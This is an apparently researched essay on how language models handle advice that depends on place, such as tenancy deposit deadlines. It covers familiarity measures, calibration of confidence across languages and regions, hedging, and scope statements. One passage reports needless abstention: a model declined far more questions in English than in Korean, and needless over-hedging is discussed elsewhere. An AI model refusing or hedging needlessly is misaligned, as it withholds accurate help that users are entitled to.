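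Min and colleagues' counting method has two steps. Before the model answers, the system looks up how often each name in the question appears in the text collection, and it retrieves documents if the average count is below 1,000. As the model writes, the system extracts each claim that links two names and checks whether both occur within the same 1,000 tokens of the collection. If they never do, it retrieves documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

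These steps resemble ecologists' two kinds of extrapolation. A rare name is like a temperature outside the training range, and two common names that never appear together are like a new combination of familiar values. But the ecological index MESS uses only the worst score, and Min and colleagues average the counts in the first step. If a question names a city with two million mentions and a by-law with ten, the average is about one million, so the question counts as familiar even though the by-law is rare.

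A name can also be common because several places use it. New South Wales, Victoria, Ontario, Ireland and New Zealand all have a Residential Tenancies Act, so a count of that name is weak evidence about any one of them. Min and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that two names can appear together in text that doesn't support the claim. For example, counting how often "Sydney" and "21 days" appear together wouldn't show that the 21-day deadline is California's.

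Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested how well phrase counts from a model's training data can, alone, identify its wrong answers. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train a small open model and counted how often phrases from each question and answer appeared. On general-knowledge questions, the counts for phrases in the question identified wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

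That is only slightly better than guessing. If half the answers are wrong, and the scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, flagging the less familiar half of the questions would catch about 57% of the wrong answers, compared with 50% for flagging half at random. The frequency of the answer itself could even mislead, because very common answers were often wrong, and "21 days" is a very common phrase.

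### Distance between questions

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. A developer could embed a set of questions with verified answers, then measure how far each new question is from the nearest one in the set. This would be the closest equivalent of the dissimilarity index, and it would take little computation once the reference set existed.

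Place may take up very little of a question. "How long does my landlord in Sydney have to return my deposit?" differs only in the city name from the same question about Los Angeles. A rambling account from another Los Angeles tenant could easily be further from the Los Angeles question than the Sydney question is, even though it has the same answer. The dissimilarity index avoids this problem by giving more weight to the predictors that matter most to the model. An ordinary embedding has no weight for jurisdiction, so a developer would do better to extract the place and topic first and compare those separately.

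The measurements also depend on the embedding model's own training data. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) warns that training on mostly English text could place texts in other languages closer together for reasons unrelated to their content. Its analysis gave similar results when repeated with two other embedding models and with a measure based on shared character sequences. The problem may be more serious for the least common languages. When Al Ghussin and colleagues used an embedding model to sort topics into cultural categories, it barely distinguished between the categories for 67% of topics in languages outside its documented coverage, compared with 46% in languages within it. If a measure of unfamiliarity is less reliable in such languages, it would fail many of the people it is meant to protect.

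None of the studies discussed here tests whether embedding distance identifies locally wrong advice. Seegmiller and Preum found that the similarity of users' messages did not by itself predict how badly models would transfer, which is a reason for doubt.

### Repeated samples and token probabilities

Asking a model the same question several times requires no access to its workings. In the test of law in three cities, answers that varied were more often wrong. But if a model treats every tenant as American, ten answers may all contain the Californian deadline, just as the trees in a random forest can all make the same wrong prediction.

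Token probabilities take almost no extra work to obtain when a provider makes them available. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens consistently predicted whether the answer was right better than any other single measure. On sets where half the answers were wrong, a simple cut-off on this average correctly classified 76% of answers as right or wrong on one general-knowledge test and 64% on another. Adding counts from the training text helped only slightly on the first test. It appeared to help more on the second, but those results varied widely between runs.

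Min and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about internal signals. In one of their examples, a model showed high confidence when it named the wrong film director and low confidence in a word copied from the question. With a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, their counting method answered 41.7% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for the best competing method.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each signal separated right from wrong among finished answers. Min and colleagues measured accuracy after a system had retrieved documents and rewritten its answer, which also depends on what the system searched for and how well it used the results. Probabilities may therefore detect wrong answers better, even if counts lead to better corrections. Neither study tested local advice, where a model can be confident because it has learned another place's rule well.

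### Paired questions that differ only in place

The most direct test is to ask a model the same question about two places where the correct answers differ. Mukherjee and colleagues built 1,700 such pairs, on matters such as which agency publishes the census. They gave the model one country and then the other, and counted a switch if it preferred the correct local answer both times. A model with three billion parameters switched on 21.4% of pairs, and a model of the same size that they trained on articles labelled with their source and country switched on 24.1%. These were small research models, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial ones.

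A simpler version doesn't require knowing the right answers. If two places are known to have different deadlines and a model gives the same one for both, at least one answer is wrong. A developer could run this check on thousands of questions and pay lawyers to review only the failures. It would miss cases where the model gives two different wrong answers.

The opposite test changes the place when the answer should stay the same. In *Does Country Matter?* (2026), changing only the country in patients' records changed whether models flagged chronic kidney disease, mainly in borderline cases. Some groups of countries produced similar results, but these groups, identified by inspection rather than a formal method, did not correspond closely to geography, health systems or how common the disease is. If the pattern holds, measures based on distance would be less reliable, because they depend on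 a model behaving similarly for similar countries.

Paired questions can reveal concept shift because they compare answers with actual local rules, which none of the ecological indices do. This comparison also takes a lot of work. Twenty questions in each of 50 countries require 1,000 verified answers, and someone has to recheck them whenever a law changes.

### Borders and well-covered neighbours

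Albury and Wodonga are on opposite sides of the Murray River in Australia. They have nearly the same climate, so a species distribution model that works in one should work in the other. But Albury is in New South Wales and Wodonga is in Victoria, and each state has its own tenancy law, so a tenant who moves across the river needs different advice.

In ecology, nearby sites are usually informative, despite sharp boundaries such as coastlines and changes of soil. In law, how similar two places are depends on who made the rule, which varies by topic. For most employment questions, Albury and Wodonga are effectively the same place because they share a federal law. For tenancy questions, Wodonga is legally closer to Melbourne, 300 km away, than to Albury. A useful measure of legal distance would therefore need a separate map for each topic.

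A neighbour with much more text may also pull answers towards its own rules. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a theory of how this could happen. It gives each pairing of a subject *k* with a task *t* a starting weight based on how often they occur in the training text:

π(*k*, *t*) = π(*k*) × π(*t* | *k*).

Suppose California appears ten times as often as Nevada in the training text, and the same share of each state's text concerns deposits. California then starts with ten times Nevada's weight. A prompt that clearly names Nevada should overcome this, but one that mentions only a Nevada suburb might not. An index based on nearness would rate the question as familiar because so much text covers a similar problem in California. The model tuned on Australian records may have failed in New Zealand for a related reason.

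Places that share a language are not interchangeable. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural topics in web text from pairs of countries with a common language. Egypt and Morocco differed by 0.079 on their scale, and India and the United States by 0.071, while random halves of one country's text typically differed by about 0.0005. The exact distances mean little because the topic labels were unreliable, matching the human consensus for only 22% of a sample. Even places with identical topics could have different deadlines, so advice that is right for one could be wrong for the other.

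The deposit question is the hardest case for any measure of familiarity when it doesn't mention a place. It describes a common problem in common words, and the training text surely contains many answers to it, so it would score as safe on every count and distance. The danger is that the model has several familiar answers and no way to choose between them.

### Looking up the local rule

A species distribution model can't improve its prediction by looking something up, so an ecologist who finds an unfamiliar site has to collect data or leave it off the map. A language model with a search tool can run a search when a case is unfamiliar. In the time-zone study, Llama 3 70B answered 33% of the hardest questions correctly, and 76% when the prompt also supplied the time zones. It could already name the right zone for 90% of the places when asked directly, so supplying the zones mostly got the model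 to use what it had learned.

Web search doesn't remove the need for a boundary, because some places have few official pages and search tools often return the wrong ones. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT models did worse with their built-in web search than without it. Those models date from 2025 and the questions were puzzles that combined several facts, so the result may not apply to newer models or simpler questions. The limits of a system that searches depend on the sources it can reach as well as on its training, and they change when a government reorganizes its website.

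A system that searches only when a question looks unfamiliar can also miss questions that need a search. It would search when asked about a small town's parking fees, but might not when asked about deposits, because that question looks familiar. For law, tax and benefits, it is safer to search whenever the answer depends on the jurisdiction.

### An area of applicability for language models

A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no published use of an area of applicability with a language model, though one search can't rule out such work, particularly under another name. Min and colleagues' threshold is the closest equivalent, since it divides questions into those the model may answer alone and those that need a source.

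A cut-off based on mentions lacks what makes the ecological version useful, an error rate that should hold inside the boundary. Min and colleagues chose a cut-off of 1,000 mentions and found that results stayed stable up to ten million. That stability is convenient for triggering a search, but users can't learn from it how often answers above the cut-off are wrong.

A developer could try to build the missing version using questions with verified answers from many jurisdictions, grouped by topic. They would hold out one jurisdiction at a time, score how unfamiliar its questions are compared with the rest, and check whether the error rate rises with the score. Holding a jurisdiction out of the reference set would not remove it from the model's training, so this would test the warning system, not the model's ability to generalize.

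The weak results for counts suggest that many errors would remain inside any boundary drawn this way. If the error rate is nearly the same on both sides, the developer should abandon the boundary and report the measured accuracy for each jurisdiction and topic.

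## Hedging: whether expressed confidence falls where accuracy falls

Counts and distances are weak guides to which answers are wrong, but a model may be able to signal its own doubt. It can hedge in words ("I think it's 14 days") or state a percentage. A developer can also read its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. For people in different places, what matters is whether this confidence changes with accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time about Los Angeles and 60% of the time about Sydney, its confidence should be 30 points lower for Sydney. For any two places A and B,

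confidence in A − confidence in B = accuracy in A − accuracy in B.

A model that is 10 points too confident in both places also meets this condition, so a full check also compares confidence with accuracy within each place.

### Three measures of confidence

**Expected calibration error** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If group *i* has *n*ᵢ of the *n* answers, accuracy *a*ᵢ and average confidence *c*ᵢ, then

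expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|.

**The Brier score** averages the squared error of each answer, (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the confidence in the answer and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

**AUROC** is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ecologists call the same statistic AUC and apply it to sites instead of answers.

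Suppose a model answers 900 questions about one place, where it is right 90% of the time, and 100 about another, where it is right 60% of the time. The table shows the three measures when the model states 90% confidence for both places, and when it lowers its confidence to 60% for the second.

| | First place | Second place | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| **90% confidence throughout** | | | |
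| Calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.114 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **60% confidence in the second place** | | | |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

If the model expresses 90% confidence everywhere, the overall gap is only 3 points, but the gap in the second place is 30. Lowering confidence for the second place removes the calibration error and raises the overall AUROC to 0.62. The AUROC rises only because confidence is now lower in the harder place. Within each place, confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator should therefore calculate all three measures separately for each place.

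*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a medical test. The model was right every time in most conditions but typically stated only 75% to 85% confidence, so it was underconfident overall. In one condition, where signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it was right 44% of the time with 73% confidence. That condition had only nine trials. If they were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, so the apparent overconfidence could be due to chance.

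Benchmarks often have too few questions about some regions to reveal such a gap. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and found that 8.4% refer to the Global South. More than a third of those concern Colombia, and nearly all the Colombian ones are about when a municipality was founded.

### When only the language changes

Most studies of model confidence across countries translate the same questions into several languages, so they test how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy in Swahili, for example, but not on questions about Tanzania.

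Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open models on AfriMMLU, 500 exam questions translated into 16 African languages. Across the seven models in the main analysis, confidence based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models also got only half as many questions right in the African languages, so the gap could mean that confidence is less reliable in those languages or that it is less reliable on hard questions in any language.

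Grimbly tried to separate these explanations in two ways. The first analysis kept only the hardest English questions, until the models were no more accurate in English than in the African languages. The gap in AUROC almost disappeared, because confidence was also a poor guide to whether answers to hard English questions were correct. The second analysis rated each question's difficulty by how often thousands of other models got the English version wrong, then compared the languages at equal difficulty. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the details of the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the cause remains unclear.

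Differences in question difficulty will also complicate comparisons between places. If a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers better for Los Angeles than for Sydney, the Sydney questions may be harder for the model. Whatever the reason, a tenant in Sydney gets less reliable warnings.

Grimbly also calculated how much the weak ranking would limit a service that passes doubtful questions to a person. If a model had to keep its error rate on African-language questions at the English level, and answered only where it was most confident, it could answer 7.6% of them. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could answer 51%. Low accuracy and weak ranking therefore each account for about half of the questions it could not answer.

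Calibration also depends on how a model's confidence is measured. In the African languages, the percentages that models stated had a calibration error of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated, so a developer who checks stated percentages only in English would miss the difference.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four kinds of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They gave 23 versions of open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language, chosen because the answers don't depend on culture or region. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges in words, and then stated percentages. The models were best calibrated in English,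 although the difference from French was not significant. Calibration still varied with language after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Token probabilities lost their advantage in a smaller test with open-ended questions, which are closer to how people ask for advice. Their calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges in words, so neither would help a reader much in deciding whether to trust an answer. Models in both studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do better.

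### When the place changes too

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) separates the effect of language from that of local knowledge most clearly. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on general-knowledge questions in English and in Marathi, a language of western India, and then on 201 new questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had covered. GPT-5.4's calibration error was 0.195 in English and 0.205 on the translated questions, but 0.421 on the local ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

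Translation alone therefore made almost no difference for these two models, while local content roughly doubled GPT-5.4's error. Part of that increase may come from the subject, because the local questions were about news and the general ones were trivia. A set of equally obscure news questions about Ohio would help show how much depends on the place.

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) also uses locally written questions instead of translated ones. Its 938 questions cover Korean culture, from traditional holidays to television shows. The best model without extended reasoning was right 31.6% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.615. Models often stated nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers. Letting the best model reason first raised its accuracy to 34.0% and cut its calibration error to 0.558. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of four strong models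 got wrong, which probably made the errors larger than they would be for typical questions about Korea. The figures therefore don't show that models are more overconfident about Korea than about other countries.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RegioZH*, had local annotators write 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions used in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, the Chinese words for "kick a ball" can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. Eleven models averaged 61% on the Taiwan questions and 32% on the Singapore ones, while people scored 83% and 80%.

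The researchers report calibration mainly for one model, GLM-4-32B. Its calibration error was 0.66 for Singapore but 0.21 for Hong Kong, although it had scored 39.8% on both regions' questions in the main test. This gap would show that confidence failed to track accuracy if the model was also equally accurate on both regions in the calibration test. But that test chose answers differently, by scoring every possible combination of options, and accuracy for Singapore was probably lower. A model that is right 39.8% of the time can be overconfident by at most 60 points, even if it is always certain, and the Singapore error was larger than that. The variety of Chinese also changes with the region, so the result does not isolate the effect of place.

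The study that comes closest to isolating the effect of place is *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026). In it, four small open models sorted event reports from Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The reports came from one database that uses the same definitions in both countries. The table shows the results when the researchers kept only classifications with at least 90% confidence.

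| Model | Nigeria: share kept | Nigeria: accuracy | Cameroon: share kept | Cameroon: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 88.8% | 64% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39% | 93.5% | 28% | 80.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 94.6% | 53% | 81.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51% | 89.2% | 45% | 77.7% |

Every model was confident less often about Cameroon than about Nigeria, but confidence did not fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. At the same confidence cut-off, accuracy was 12 to 20 points lower for Cameroon. An organization that tested Llama in Nigeria and accepted every classification with confidence above 90% would expect about one in nine to be wrong, but in Cameroon nearly one in three would be.

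The events in the two countries differ, and in Cameroon the models often confused strategic developments with violence against civilians. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because the reports were harder to classify, but confidence should have fallen by as much. The main limits of this evidence are that the models were small and that classifying a report is simpler than giving advice.

### Differences between people

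There is much less evidence on how models' confidence varies across groups of people. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that disparities in confidence by race, gender and age could worsen inequities in healthcare, education and law. This warning is a reason to test for such disparities, but it doesn't show whether a model's confidence falls with its accuracy when a patient's age or pregnancy changes the right treatment.

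None of the calibration studies above varies the person while holding language and place fixed. They leave several shifts untested:

- patients who need different treatment because of age, pregnancy or kidney disease
- people whose immigration status changes which benefits they can claim
- tenants with different rights in the same city, such as those in Sydney with a Rentstart loan
- people who describe the same problem in different styles or dialects

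A paired test could cover each of these. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, for example, models were about 10 points less accurate when a patient described the case than when the account came from a doctor's notes. Recording the models' confidence in both versions would show whether it also fell by about 10 points.

### What rescaling can fix

If a model is overconfident in one place, a developer can rescale its confidence after the fact. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's score for each possible answer by a number *T* before converting the scores to probabilities:

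*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*).

If two possible answers have probabilities of 98% and 2%, setting *T* to 2 changes them to 87.5% and 12.5%. This lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change which answer it ranks first.

When Zheng and colleagues raised *T* from 1 to 2, the calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.07 for Hong Kong and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Singapore. Accuracy did not change in any region. One global correction would not work for both, because the setting that nearly fixed calibration for Hong Kong still left it badly wrong for Singapore.

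In the Nigerian and Cameroonian data, temperature scaling barely changed the Brier scores. A more flexible method, which learns a separate correction for each level of confidence, improved them by 17% on average for Nigeria and 28% for Cameroon. Learning these corrections requires verified answers from each country, which developers are least likely to have for the countries where models do worst.

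Even a good correction to a model's confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Grimbly rescaled confidence separately for each African language and cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05. The share of questions that a model could answer at the English error rate stayed at about 7.5%, because rescaling left the answers in the same order of confidence. A reader who sees "40% confident" instead of "90% confident" has a more accurate warning, but still can't tell which 40% of such answers are right.

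### How readers take hedges

A hedge also has to change what the reader does. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw openings such as "I think it's..." from an AI system's answers to hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up.

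People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. The researchers suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them as a warning. A developer who tested a hedge only on English readers would therefore overestimate how much it protects Japanese readers.

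Rathi and colleagues estimated the overall danger by multiplying two rates:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong.

For GPT-4o, this was 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%, in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and it combines reliance rates measured on geography questions with error rates from a different test. GPT-4o and the study's other models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about readers are probably less outdated, though people may treat chatbots differently now.

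Terranova and colleagues instead asked how confident an AI system seems when it uses a particular expression. For each of 560 expressions, seven to ten native speakers gave a lower and an upper limit for that confidence. The limits were on average 22 to 29 points apart, depending on the language, so even one reader takes a hedge to cover a wide range. Compared with speakers of the other languages, Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain expressions as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most certain expressions as less confident.

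Readers can notice that an answer sounds unsure and rely on it anyway, so the last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the high reliance on Japanese answers. The expressions in the seven languages weren't exact translations of each other, so some of the differences may come from the wording a model produced in each language.

Both studies group readers by language, so neither shows whether English speakers in different places, such as Lagos and London, read "probably" in the same way.

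A hedge still seems better than none. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. A model that stops hedging when asked about an unfamiliar country would therefore seem more confident, even if its answers contain no expressions of certainty.

### Needless hedging

A model can also hedge too much about places where it is accurate. If its answers about Californian tenants' deposits are right 98% of the time but include "I'm not certain, so consult a lawyer", some tenants will pay for advice they don't need, and others will give up on money they are owed. Readers who often see hedges on correct answers may also learn to ignore them where the model is less accurate.

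Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that eleven models, all now superseded, averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The same models were overconfident on hard tests but underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

One test varied difficulty precisely by asking models to guess how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. Models averaged 34% confidence that their guesses were within one year, when the true probability was 10%, and 81% confidence that they were within 20 years, when it was 92%.

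The true probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, but confidence rose by only 46, or about 56% as much. If confidence responded to place in the same way, a 30-point fall in accuracy would lower it by only about 17 points. The model would then be too confident about Sydney, too doubtful about Los Angeles, or both. This is an extrapolation from a test that did not vary place. Stated confidence also correlated much more closely with true probability in the five reasoning models (0.94) than in the other six (0.48).

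Abstention, the strongest form of hedging, can be needless too. In Ko and colleagues' test, the model that did best without extended reasoning, a Korean one, declined 6.1% of the questions in Korean but 44.9% of the same questions in English. When it reasoned first, it declined only 0.6% in English. Its share of right answers rose from 8.5% to 15.3%, while its share of wrong ones rose from about 47% to 84%. So some of the refusals had been needless, but most had probably prevented a wrong answer, and a developer can't distinguish the two by counting refusals alone.

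*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) calculates a more direct measure for each language, the share of correct answers that a model gives with low confidence. The same measure for each country would show where a model hedges needlessly.

AI advice systems should hedge according to their measured accuracy, rather than hedging more about every country in the Global South. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models invented figures about AI more often for countries in the Global North than for those in the Global South. This may be partly because small numbers, which were more common for the Global South, were easier to get approximately right. The result doesn't show that models know Global South countries better, only that which region has more errors can depend on the question and how researchers score the answers.

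A standard disclaimer on every answer also fails, because "Laws vary, so check with a professional" lowers the apparent confidence of right and wrong answers equally, in every place. Answers about Los Angeles and Sydney then show the same confidence, just as they would if the model never hedged.

### "I am unsure" and "this holds only in California"

Doubt about an answer can come from gaps in the model's knowledge or from missing information about where the user lives. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit but doesn't name a place, and 60% of the people who ask that question live in California. The model is almost certain of California's deadline, and no other place has the same one. "It's probably 21 days" then expresses the right amount of confidence, since the answer is right for 60% of the people who receive it.

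But the hedge doesn't help anyone much. The Californian tenant gets a correct rule with needless doubt attached, and the Sydney tenant gets a wrong rule that they have reason to think is probably right. Good calibration across all users can't fix this, because the answer is right for some of them and wrong for others. Stating the scope avoids the problem, because the system can say "In California, it's 21 days" with almost full confidence.

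By contrast, a hedge is needed when the tenant has named a small town and the model has learned little about its rules. Repeating the town's name doesn't make the answer more certain, so the system should either tell the tenant that the answer is uncertain or look the rule up.

An answer may need to state both the jurisdiction it assumes and its uncertainty. If a model assumes New South Wales but is unreliable on that state's law, its answer should name the state and say that the deadline needs checking. Otherwise it would mislead a tenant in Melbourne about which state's law it describes, and a tenant in Sydney about how reliable the deadline is.

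The calibration measures above don't capture this distinction if a test has only one accepted answer per question. Suppose the answer key gives the rule for New South Wales. "It's 21 days" and "In California, it's 21 days" would both count as wrong, and high confidence would count against both, although the second is true. To score these answers fairly, an evaluator has to record separately whether the rule is right for the place named in the answer, whether that place is the user's, and how much confidence the answer expresses.

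## Scope statements: how an answer can say where it applies

When a tenant asks about a deposit without saying where they live, a model can respond with a question about their location, an answer labeled with the place it applies to, or one of several other replies. A tenant in Sydney would get different information from each.

### Six replies to the deposit question

The table shows what a tenant in Sydney would learn from six replies to "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?"

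| Approach | Reply | What the Sydney tenant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which city do you rent in?" | Nothing yet, but the next reply can give the right rule |
| State the assumed place first | "In California, your landlord has 21 days after you move out." | That this deadline is for somewhere else |
| Answer for several places | "California: 21 days after you move out. New York City: 14 days. New South Wales: a state agency holds the money. Claim it online, and your landlord has up to 14 days to accept." | The right rule, because New South Wales is on the list |
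| Give only what holds everywhere | "The deadline depends on where you rent. Keep your lease and any photos of the property." | That there is a local rule to find |
| Look up the local source | "You mentioned living in Sydney. According to the NSW Government, you claim the bond online, and your landlord then has up to 14 days to accept." | The right rule and where to check it |
| Refer to a local authority | "I can't give a deadline without knowing your local law. Ask your local tenancy authority." | That someone else has the answer |

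All six replies are better for this tenant than "Your landlord has 21 days," which doesn't name a place. A tenant in Los Angeles would rank them differently, because the second reply answers their question at once and the last leaves out a rule that the model has learned.

The list of places is useful here only because it includes New South Wales. Adding more places would help a few more people but make the reply harder to read, so Wang and Suresh recommend keeping such comparisons brief.

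Advice that holds everywhere is harder to find than it seems. For example, a model might tell a tenant to write to the landlord and ask for the deposit back, but in Sydney the landlord doesn't hold the deposit. If a model leaves out everything that depends on local law, it may have little advice left to give.

The system needs a location to look up the rule. The reply in the table uses Sydney because the tenant mentioned it in an earlier conversation, but they may have moved since. Naming the city in the reply lets the tenant correct it.

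The last reply is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong. Abstaining makes sense when the tenant has named a small town and the model can't find its rules, but less so when only the location is missing, because the tenant can supply that in one word.

A reply can combine several of these approaches, as in "In California, it's 21 days after you move out. If you rent somewhere else, tell me where and I'll look it up." A tenant in California can stop reading after the first sentence, and everyone else knows what to do next. Wang and Suresh advise that a model answering for a single country should name it at the beginning. Then even someone who reads only the first line will see it.

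### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess would on average cost more than the question. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the wrong place, *H* the harm of a wrong answer and *B* the burden of answering the question. The model should ask when

*p* × *H* > *B*.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the tenant doesn't live in the assumed place, a wrong deadline does 10 units of harm, and answering a question is a burden of 1 unit. The expected harm from guessing is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, which is more than 1, so asking is better. With the same harm and burden, asking is better whenever the chance of having the wrong place is above 10%.

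The table applies the rule to two other questions, with invented values for harm and burden.

| Question | Chance of the wrong place | Harm | Expected loss | Burden of asking | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Answer, naming the city |
| Deadline for returning a deposit | 40% | 10 | 4 | 1 | Ask |
| Which number to call for chest pain | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | Answer at once for several countries |

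New York and Minnesota both have a city called Rochester. A user who asks for colleges in Rochester and gets a list for the wrong city loses a few seconds, so asking which one they meant would take more time than it saves.

In the emergency, a wrong number could do great harm, but so could a delay. The burden of asking is 60 instead of 1, so the rule favours answering immediately. The system can give a short list of emergency numbers instead of guessing one. If the list cuts the chance of leaving out the caller's country from 40% to 5%, the expected loss falls from 40 to 5.

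The rule compares asking with a guess that doesn't name a place. Naming the place reduces the harm, because some of the people it doesn't apply to will notice. Let *q* be the share of them who do. They lose only the effort of sending another message, which is about the same as the burden of a question. The expected loss is then

*p* × [(1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *B*].

If half of these people notice the scope statement, the expected loss for the deposit question is 0.4 × (5 + 0.5) = 2.2, so asking is still better. If 90% notice, the loss is 0.4 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.76, so stating the place is better. The two options break even when about 83% notice.

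One weakness of the rule is that it averages over everyone who asks. Suppose 95% of the people who ask about tax in Chinese want mainland China's rules, and a wrong answer has a harm of 10. Assuming mainland China then has an expected loss of only 0.5, so under the rule the model shouldn't ask which country the user means. But the whole loss falls on the other 5%. Naming the country in the answer barely inconveniences the majority, so a model should do that even when it has no reason to ask.

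Second, the rule assumes that the model will answer correctly once it has the location. If it would get the Sydney rule wrong half the time, the question prevents a loss of 2 instead of 4. That is still worth a burden of 1, but the tenant would be better off if the model also looked up the Sydney rule.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states a similar rule in words. A model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. It should first look for the missing information in the context, files or a web search. It should then usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous.

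In one of the document's examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The approved answer lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking which city the user means counts as a violation.

In another example, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. The approved answer is to ask which team the user means, unless the user's support for one of them is in the model's memory. Giving the San Francisco roster without that context is a violation, even though the answer names the team. The document doesn't explain why the two examples differ. A wrong guess is perhaps more likely with three well-known teams, and the rejected answer doesn't include an invitation to correct it.

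Sometimes the model can't ask anyone. In a third example, a developer wants a piece of code translated into JavaScript, with no other output. The approved answer uses a code comment to state its assumption about where the code will run. Advice for a printed leaflet or an automated email could likewise name the place where it applies.

None of these examples involves a legal rule that changes with location. OpenAI has a separate rule for legal, medical and financial questions, under which the model should give information instead of definitive advice and must include a short disclaimer that it isn't a professional, a recommendation to see one, or both. An answer such as "I'm not a lawyer, but your landlord has 21 days" includes the disclaimer but omits that the 21-day limit applies in California.

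OpenAI also gives its disclaimer rule more force than its rule about stating assumptions. Developers can override the disclaimer rule only with an explicit instruction, but context alone can override the rule about assumptions because it is a guideline, the lowest level of authority. A company that tells a model to give a single short answer might unintentionally remove the scope statement. When Wang and Suresh gave models such an instruction, most answers in English used American rules.

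The guidance on crises comes closest to handling an unknown location. In one example, a distressed user believes that newscasters are reading their thoughts. The approved answer tells the user to contact local emergency services or a crisis line right away, gives 988 as the number in the United States, and tells people elsewhere to check with local health services. In another example, where the user is known to be in the United States, the approved answer gives 988 without a note for other countries.

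These details come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead, and that its released models don't yet fully follow it. GPT-5.4 came out about four months after the October version, but in the test by Ceron and colleagues it still presented American rules as universal in some answers.

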